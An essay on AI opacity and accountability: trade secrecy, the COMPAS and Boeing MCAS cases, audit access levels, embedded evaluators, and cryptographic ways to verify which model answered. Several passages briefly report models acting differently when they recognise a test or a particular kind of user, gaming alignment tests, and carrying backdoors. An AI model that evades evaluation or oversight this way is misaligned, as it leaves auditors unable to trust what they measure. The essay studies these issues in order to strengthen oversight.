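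The EU's AI Act requires providers to register many high-risk systems in a public database. Systems for law enforcement, migration and asylum go into a section that only certain authorities can see. Curtin and Fia recommend limiting secrecy from the outset and giving civil society more influence in the forums where agencies such as Frontex make decisions.

### Would the same reasons justify refusing an inspector?

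Most of these reasons are arguments against making the information public, and they are much weaker when applied to an inspector who must keep it confidential.

| Reason | As a case against publication | As a case against showing an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Strong for methods that rivals could copy | Weak, unless the inspector might leak them or join a rival |
| Legal exposure | Explains the company's reluctance, but does not show that secrecy benefits anyone else | Very weak, since finding breaches may be the inspector's job |
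| Security and misuse | Strong for weights, data sources that attackers could poison, and ways around safeguards | Moderate, since each person with access adds some risk, though the inspector could work on the company's premises |
| Gaming | Depends on how well the system is designed | Very weak, since the system does not judge the inspector |
| Public security | Strong for some operational details, weak for the mere existence of most systems | Weak if the inspector has security clearance |

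Under the EU's AI Act, providers of foundation models must prepare information for the authorities, information for integrators, a policy on complying with copyright, and a public summary of the training content (Margoni and King, 2026, *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*). The authorities may therefore learn things that rivals and the public do not.

Confidential inspection protects trade secrets but can disadvantage the people a system affects. A benefit claimant would have to trust the inspector's verdict without seeing the evidence, and the inspector's duty of confidentiality might prevent a full explanation. Inspection also works only if the inspector gets enough access and can report problems freely.

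### How secrecy and complexity reinforce each other

An organisation that does not want to explain its system can say it is too complex for anyone to understand. If the organisation also keeps the system secret, outsiders cannot test that claim or do the research that might make the system easier to understand. Circuit tracing, for example, requires access to a model's internal activations, which customers do not get through an API. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing for the models that probably used the most. Outsiders may therefore be least able to study some of the models that most need outside scrutiny.

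Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help check claims for childcare benefits. It disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When people challenged the system, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly defended decisions by saying the algorithm had made them. Without the inputs, nobody could have explained even a simple calculation. The families also could not tell whether the algorithm was too complex to explain or the officials merely lacked access to the relevant facts.

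Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. Anyone who puts a system into use has decided it is good enough for some purpose, and must have had goals, assumptions and evidence when making that decision. They can disclose these even if nobody can trace a particular output. An advertising company, for instance, may be unable to say why one person saw one advertisement, but it still knows that the system brings in enough clicks to be worth paying for. If an organisation had no adequate grounds for using a system, Kroll thinks people should call this malpractice instead of blaming the technology.

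On this view, the housing office should ask the integrator what the assistant is for, what the integrator assumed about caseworkers' questions, and which test results it relied on to decide that the assistant was ready. These questions should concern the office more than getting an explanation for each answer, and the integrator could answer them without being able to read the model's weights.

Kroll's argument works best for systems with a definite purpose. The provider of a foundation model may never have considered housing benefit, and would then have no reasons to disclose for thinking the model suited to it. Kroll also accepts that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, and that understanding them may require careful experiments. Full disclosure of the developer's reasons might reveal only that the developer relied on a test record, which cannot establish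 a bound.

Organisations can also offer explanations instead of disclosure, which some scholars of European law criticise. One common technique uses a second, simpler model to produce reasons for the outputs of a model that stays secret. Suppose a bank's secret model refuses loans mainly because of the applicant's postcode, and most people in the affected postcodes have low incomes. The simpler model might give "low income" as the reason for nearly every refusal. The bank would be choosing how to explain its own conduct. The reason would sound acceptable, and applicants could not discover that it was wrong because no outsider could compare it with the secret model.

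Disclosure has limits too, since an applicant could learn little from a file containing billions of weights. But a journalist, researcher or regulator could study the model on the applicant's behalf, perhaps by changing only the postcode in many applications and counting the refusals. An explanation is more useful when someone independent can check it this way.

### A secret score in a criminal court

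In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin later compared with a short, readable rule. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three measures. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

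Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores, because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the information about him used in the tool, much of which came from his criminal record, and that the company had published a guide to the kinds of factors the tool used.

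These checks could reveal a wrong input, such as a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not how much weight the tool gave to each factor. If the company had given too much weight to a person's age at first arrest, for example, the score could be misleading even if every input was correct, and a defendant could not discover this from their own file.

The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports that include the scores to warn judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

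The scores may not have harmed Loomis, since the judge said the sentence would have been the same without them. But the company could have kept its formula from competitors without keeping it from the court, because an expert could have examined it under a confidentiality order. Complexity may not have been a good excuse either, since Rudin's much simpler rule was about as accurate.

### A function that pilots did not know about

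Kroll mentions aviation as a field in which complex systems still come with robust safety guarantees. On 29 October 2018, two weeks after Kroll's paper appeared, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll to 346. In both cases, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

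MCAS was ordinary software with no trained model. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines affected handling in certain steep manoeuvres. In the original design, MCAS acted only if one sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air *and* another detected strong acceleration. It could then move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees.

In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. The company dropped the acceleration requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. MCAS could also act again after a pilot had corrected it. A fault in one sensor could now trigger a much more powerful version of MCAS.

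When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, the officials responsible for training requirements did not know about this change and knew only of the weaker version. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials about the change. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

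Other Boeing employees had told a different group at the FAA, but the officials deciding on training did not have the information. An international panel that reviewed the certification found that Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted.

Boeing's motive was largely commercial. It wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the new aircraft without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Notes from a 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training. Boeing therefore had an incentive to withhold the information from regulators, rather than from competitors or attackers.

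The secrecy also undermined the assumption in Boeing's safety analysis that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within seconds. Boeing had never told the pilots of the first aircraft that MCAS existed. Disclosure alone did not solve the problem. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by the time of the second crash, but the pilots still could not regain control. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act, and the FAA required simulator training. An engineer who read a full description of the 2016 design could have seen that it depended on one sensor.

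## Can outsiders check a system they are not fully shown?

An engineer could have found the weakness in MCAS by reading its design, but test flights with a working sensor would not have revealed it. What outsiders can learn about an AI system likewise depends on which parts and records its maker lets them examine.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access that an auditor might have:

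| Access | What the auditor can use | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for any input | Finding failures and estimating how often they occur |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Seeing how close the system came to a different answer |
| White-box | The weights and activations, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Searching for failures systematically, studying mechanisms and uncovering hidden abilities |
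| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to a decision or dataset, and seeing what the developer never tested |

Suppose the city hires an auditor for its housing-benefit assistant. With black-box access, the auditor might ask whether an adult son's income counts and get the right answer. Grey-box access might reveal that the model gave "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, so a slightly different question could easily get the wrong answer.

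With white-box access, an auditor can use the kind of calculation that guides training, rather than guesswork, to find which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a wrong answer. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to uncover abilities that it has but normally does not use. For instance, a little extra training may make a model answer dangerous questions that it had learned to refuse.

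An auditor who has the weights still needs outside-the-box access to tell whether the provider trained the model on the questions in a published test, which would make its score misleading. With only black-box access, auditors also can't study components separately. If the safety filter blocked every bad answer during an audit, the auditor would not know how often the model had produced one.

Google argued in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also describe a compromise for companies that fear theft, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

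Auditors who can inspect a system's internals still need to query it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. The paper goes too far in calling the results of such audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, since some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and their behaviour can also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, varied the user's apparent identity but kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company.

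Records can also overwhelm an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team.

### Evaluators inside the companies

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, most publicly known outside audits of leading models had used black-box access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators among their staff. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

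Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions about the risks. Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, for this role. Six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team.

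OpenAI agreed to narrower projects with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

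Anthropic and OpenAI can both redact confidential information from evaluators' reports. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and Amodei said it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can ask them to delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but customers would meanwhile be using a system with a flaw they didn't know about. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

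Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the investigations and considers the assessors credible.

Other critics object to embedding evaluators in companies at all. Chiodo warns that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects commercial and political interests to influence what companies redact.

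*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects Amodei's comparison of METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR has only about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. It takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

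These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they do not show that its findings are wrong. In May 2026, it published criticism of Anthropic, finding that part of a company risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and saying it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). However, outsiders cannot know whether evaluators have held back other criticism to protect their access.

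Even a fully independent evaluator may have little effect if nobody has to act on the findings. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside evaluation also needs measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities.

### A report without its best evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a reader can learn from an inspection whose details remain secret. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of that speedup came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If AI speeds up its own development, a company may build more capable models before outsiders finish evaluating the previous ones.

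Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Most earlier audits relied on this kind of black-box access.

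Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

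Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state where redactions mattered and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

A reader therefore learns what METR's staff concluded after seeing the evidence, and which conclusions depend on hidden material, but cannot check whether that material supports a figure of 2 better than one of 1.3. Even if METR is honest, its judgement could be wrong, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work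 harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

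The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number. No amount of querying the model would have exposed this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

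Outside assessments can be done without heavy redaction. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents inside the companies, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment may have been more sensitive because it concerned how a company gets ahead of its rivals.

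### Is there anything to verify yet?

An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be true or false. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in but writes here in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' statements about the danger of losing control of AI are usually too general to verify or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests.

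Cotra concludes that evaluators should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, as scientists do. They should form hypotheses about the risks, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, which are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists who have less to gain from fast development could join the debate about standards. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to hire a friendly evaluator without being criticised for it.

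Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and acknowledges that METR did not publish the prompts it used in the Hugging Face investigation. The November assessment, published six weeks after the essay, fell much further short of this ideal. It also supports Cotra's point about vague claims. The phrase "Not yet by a factor of 2" contains a number, but people still disputed what it would lead a reader to believe.

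A company could reply that publishing the evidence would help its competitors and speed up the race to develop AI. If so, disclosure could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Outsiders cannot judge this argument without knowing what the company withheld. An evaluator who has seen the redacted material could give an opinion, but METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

Cotra's argument is about loss of control, but some claims about AI systems are precise enough to check now, such as the provider's claim that a particular model produced a particular answer. The housing office would want to check this if it had approved one version of a model and the provider might have substituted a cheaper one.

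### Testing for a substitute

One method compares the frequencies of different answers. Suppose the approved model is one with published weights, so the integrator can run its own copy. Asked to pick a number from 1 to 10, that copy chooses 7 in 60% of trials, while a cheaper model chooses it in 45%. The integrator sends the same request to the provider 100 times. If the provider is running the approved model with the same settings, the number of 7s should be around 60, with a standard deviation of

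√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9

A result of 45 would be about three standard deviations too low, and chance alone would produce a result that low only about 0.2% of the time. A real test would use many prompts and compare whole answers. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin applied such a test to 31 commercial API services for Meta's open Llama models. Answers from 11 of the services differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

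This method is cheap and needs no cooperation from the provider, but a dishonest provider can defeat it. If the provider sent only 1% of requests to the cheaper model, the share of 7s would fall by 0.15 percentage points, and the integrator would need about 960,000 requests for that drop to reach three standard deviations. A provider that recognised the test could also send the test requests to the promised model. If the weights are secret, the integrator has no copy for comparison, so it can detect that the answers have changed since March but can't tell whether the March answers came from the promised model.

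### Asking the chip

Secure hardware offers another kind of evidence. Some chips have a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and a secret key for signing messages. Attestation works roughly as follows:

1. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old reply.
2. The chip, or trusted software running in its protected area, calculates a hash of the program and the weights.
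3. The chip signs the hash and the random number.
4. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's public records and compares the hash with that of the approved system.

The weights stay secret, because the customer sees only their hash. The slowdown for large models is often below 10%. However, the customer has to trust the chip maker and the security of the chip. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts signing keys from widely used server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest provider or cloud host would have.

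### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it, and it does not depend on trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The provider then sends each answer with a proof that the model with those weights produced it from the prompt.

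The customer can check the proof without repeating the whole computation, because such proofs rely on random checks that a false result would almost certainly fail. For example, suppose a provider multiplies two tables of numbers:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The provider claims that the product, C, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

The last number should be 50. A checker can catch the error without redoing the multiplication by picking a random list r, which the provider could not have predicted, and testing whether A(Br) = Cr. If r is (2, 3), the left side is (104, 236) and the right side is (104, 239), so the claim is false. For tables with n rows and columns, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of the usual n³. The difference is large for a language model, because most of its computation is multiplying large tables. This checker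 can see A and B, but cryptography allows similar checks on numbers that the provider has committed to and kept hidden.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that does this for a large model. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

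- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model.
- One H100, a high-end AI chip, can produce proofs for about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 20 seconds.
- Producing an answer with a proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it without one, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

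Proving every answer would be impractical for a provider with a billion users, but perhaps not for the housing office. If its caseworkers asked 500 questions a day and each came to 4,000 tokens including the guidance, one chip could produce the proofs in about five hours a day at that speed.

Customers could also ask for proofs of a random sample of the answers they had already received. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 10% of requests, 30 such checks would have only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing it. But the software that answered the question and the software that produced the proof would have to do exactly the same arithmetic, because a rounding difference could make an honest provider fail the check.

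The computing overhead may fall, though probably not to zero. Guo measured an overhead of 110 to 190 times for each non-linear operation, such as ReLU, which multiplication and addition alone cannot perform. Guo also proved that this overhead cannot be reduced by more than a constant factor. Most of a language model's work is linear, so these figures do not directly give the overhead for the whole model.

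The proofs also depend on the checking software. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol and a slow reference version of the checker. They do not promise that the technical paper, the verified protocol and the running code match exactly.

### What a proof of identity leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced the answer, but not that the answer is right or the model is safe. A model with a backdoor would produce valid proofs whether or not someone used the trigger. Attestation and statistical tests have the same limitation.

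Knowing which model answered is more useful when someone has already examined that model. An auditor with white-box access could test the model in March, confirm that the provider's commitment matches the model's weights, and publish both the results and the commitment. In June, the housing office could use the proofs to verify that the same model was still answering its caseworkers, without seeing the weights or taking the provider's word for it. The office would still depend on the quality of the auditor's work.

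A proof about the model also does not cover the rest of the assistant. If the search supplied a consultation paper instead of the current guidance, the model's answer could be wrong even though the proof was still valid.

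## Is it wrong to release a system whose behaviour cannot be guaranteed?

Suppose the housing office has tested its assistant, restricted where claimants' records can go and hired an auditor, but still cannot rule out wrong answers about benefits. It has to decide whether to let caseworkers use the assistant anyway. The decision depends partly on whether people can be justified in trusting a system they do not understand, and partly on who will be held responsible for its mistakes.

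### Trusting a process nobody can follow

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to someone who does not know all its relevant elements. They read those elements as the steps of a justification. To justify a simulation's result this way, a scientist would need access to every step and enough time to check it. Nobody can do this for a large simulation, which seems to imply that scientists are never justified in believing its results.

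Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If the machine made a good cup today and "remains at your disposal", tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. A good cup made by luck on a bad machine doesn't make another good cup likely.

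Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, also asks scientists for reasons to think so. They name four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
- a history of successes and failures with the techniques involved
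- expert knowledge, which is rather weak on its own

For example, researchers compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other tracked whole populations and the travel between them. Both put the epidemic's peak at nearly the same time. The population model predicted 5–10% more infections, which the researchers traced to its simpler representation of who meets whom.

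Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to a broader range of algorithms. It is a good answer to complexity, because the housing office does not have to read the model's weights. But the sources of reliability are harder to use for a layered assistant. Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. The two epidemic simulations also shared their starting conditions, so their agreement could not have revealed an error in those conditions.

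A history of success helps only if the same model is still in use. If the provider replaces the model in June, the record from March is about a different model. The provider could reasonably reply that its method of building and testing models has not changed and has a good record, but each release then counts as only one trial of that method. Ten releases without a serious fault would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 26% of releases have one, because at a 26% fault rate the chance of ten faultless releases is 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

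Secrecy is a separate obstacle. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people with a stake in a system, including the public, must assess whether it is trustworthy rather than assume that its results are correct. A provider with thousands of good test results may be justified in trusting its model, but if it keeps them confidential, the housing office has only the provider's word. Under computational reliabilism, people can trust a process without understanding it, but they still need evidence that it is reliable.

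Humphreys also thinks a single serious error could be reason to stop calling a system reliable. His example is a face-recognition system that nearly always identifies the right suspect but once accuses an innocent person. A reliabilist can correctly answer that one error hardly changes the error rate, but a low error rate was never evidence that the system would not accuse an innocent person.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

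The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these participants had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group.

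London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causes are poorly understood. Less accurate models can harm patients, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some offsetting benefit.

London's argument comes with strict conditions. In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the hospital data, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care could have killed these patients. To prevent such errors, London calls for each system to be used only for the exact task for which it has been validated, tested in trials against current practice, and checked again as conditions change.

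These conditions are harder to meet for the housing assistant than for aspirin. Aspirin will be the same molecule next year, but the assistant's model, search index and prompt may have changed. A regulator approves a drug for particular uses, whereas the provider of a foundation model may sell it for almost any purpose. To follow London's advice, the office would have to test the whole assistant on benefit questions and repeat the tests after significant changes.

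Accuracy in a trial can also overstate the benefit in practice. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque system is right in 95%, but doctors follow it only half the time. An interpretable system is right in 90%, and doctors follow it nine times out of ten. If their choice to follow a system doesn't depend on how hard the case is, doctors will be right in 87.5% of cases with the opaque system and 89% with the interpretable one.

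How much the system can do on its own also matters. In a 2025 review of this debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. Similarly, the housing office could let the assistant suggest answers for a caseworker to check, but forbid it to refuse claims by itself.

### Do critics ask more of machines than of people?

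Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. A loan officer may judge an applicant in the first few seconds by clothes and grooming, and later give a respectable reason that the officer sincerely believes. Nobody can inspect the officer's brain to check. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they think the explanation should resemble the reasons people give one another rather than describe the system's internal workings.

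For most claimants this seems right. When the office refuses a claim, the claimant needs to know which rule and facts led to the refusal, and a table of weights would not help. However, the argument concerns transparency, and two equally opaque decision-makers can differ in how safe they are to rely on.

Hill objects in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human thinking, though opaque, evolved slowly and is much the same from person to person, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. Long experience of human officials therefore helps people predict how the next official may go wrong, but experience of one model may be little help in predicting how its successor will. Hill gives the example of racial discrimination, which people practise in predictable ways but an AI might practise in new ways that are better hidden. Günther and Kasirzadeh,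 in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

Hill offers no measurements, and the contrast may be too sharp, since successive models from one company can have much in common. But another difference arises when many people use the same system. Suppose each caseworker misjudges 5% of claims, and a second caseworker reviews every decision. If their errors are independent and the reviewer corrects every error they notice, only 0.25% of claims end with the wrong decision. If both caseworkers instead accept the same assistant's answer, and it is wrong on 5% of claims, then 5% of claims still end with the wrong decision.

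Caseworkers' errors are not fully independent either, because caseworkers share the same training and manuals. Even Knight and Leveson's programmers, who worked separately, made some of the same mistakes. But people's errors are independent enough for a second opinion to be useful. If the city gives every caseworker the same assistant, it could lose much of that benefit, even if the assistant is as accurate as the caseworkers. It is therefore fair to require more of the assistant than of one caseworker.

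### The responsibility gap

When a caseworker makes a mistake, the claimant can hold a person responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some machines, no person can be held responsible. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

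A machine that learns while in use does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to do this, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn there. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with harms that nobody can justly be held responsible for.

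The housing assistant is a weaker case than the Mars vehicle, because its model does not learn from each caseworker. Its weights stay fixed until the provider changes them, so the office can test it before using it. Matthias replies to a similar point about statistics in a footnote, saying that a good success rate is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine" and does not settle who is responsible.

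People can be responsible for taking a risk even when they could not have predicted how the harm would occur. An office that knows the assistant's error rate knows roughly how many wrong answers to expect each day. It cannot predict which claimants they will affect, but it can decide whether those claimants will have a quick way to get the error corrected. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without adequate warning of its dangers.

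### A wrongly refused claim

Suppose the assistant again leaves out the word "proposed", this time when it draws on a consultation paper about ending housing benefit for households with a working adult child. A caseworker relies on the answer and refuses the claim of a woman whose son has moved back home, and she falls behind with her rent.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computerised societies were losing accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits the four barriers to accountability she identified. One is "many hands", the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility when several people contributed to an outcome. The others are that people treat bugs as unavoidable, that they blame the computer, and that the software industry owns its products without accepting liability for them.

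However, people can still be at fault when many others were involved. The caseworker made the final decision, and should have noticed that the source was a consultation paper if the assistant displayed it and there was time to open it. If the city expected 60 decisions a day, the caseworker may not have had time, in which case much of the blame belongs to the managers who set that target.

The city chose to use the assistant. It also knew that the proposal was not in force, and could have kept the paper out of the index or labelled it clearly. The integrator knew that the search ranked recent documents higher and that the prompt required short answers. It was probably in the best position to foresee the problem, and one test with an old consultation paper might have revealed it.

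The provider had probably never considered housing benefit. It would deserve some blame if its tests had shown that the model often drops words such as "proposed" and it had not told customers. The company that sold the filter promised to catch abusive language and personal data, and the answer contained neither, so the company did nothing wrong unless it had advertised the filter as a check on accuracy. The cloud host did nothing wrong either, because its computers worked as they should. The claimant bears the loss, although she had no control over any of this.

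Finding someone to blame would not solve everything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias describes only one of at least four gaps, which have different causes. In the housing office, the gaps and some possible remedies might look like this:

| Gap | How it could arise | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves blame | Each party made a reasonable choice given what it knew | Agree beforehand who must check what |
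| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their actions to one another | The caseworker cannot say why the assistant gave that answer | Show caseworkers the passages behind each answer |
| Public accountability: officials cannot justify a decision to the public | The integrator refuses to reveal how the search ranks documents | Require disclosure in the contract |
| Active responsibility: people do not see, or cannot fulfil, their duty to prevent harm | Nobody thinks it is their job to remove documents that are not in force | Give a named official the job, the training and the authority |

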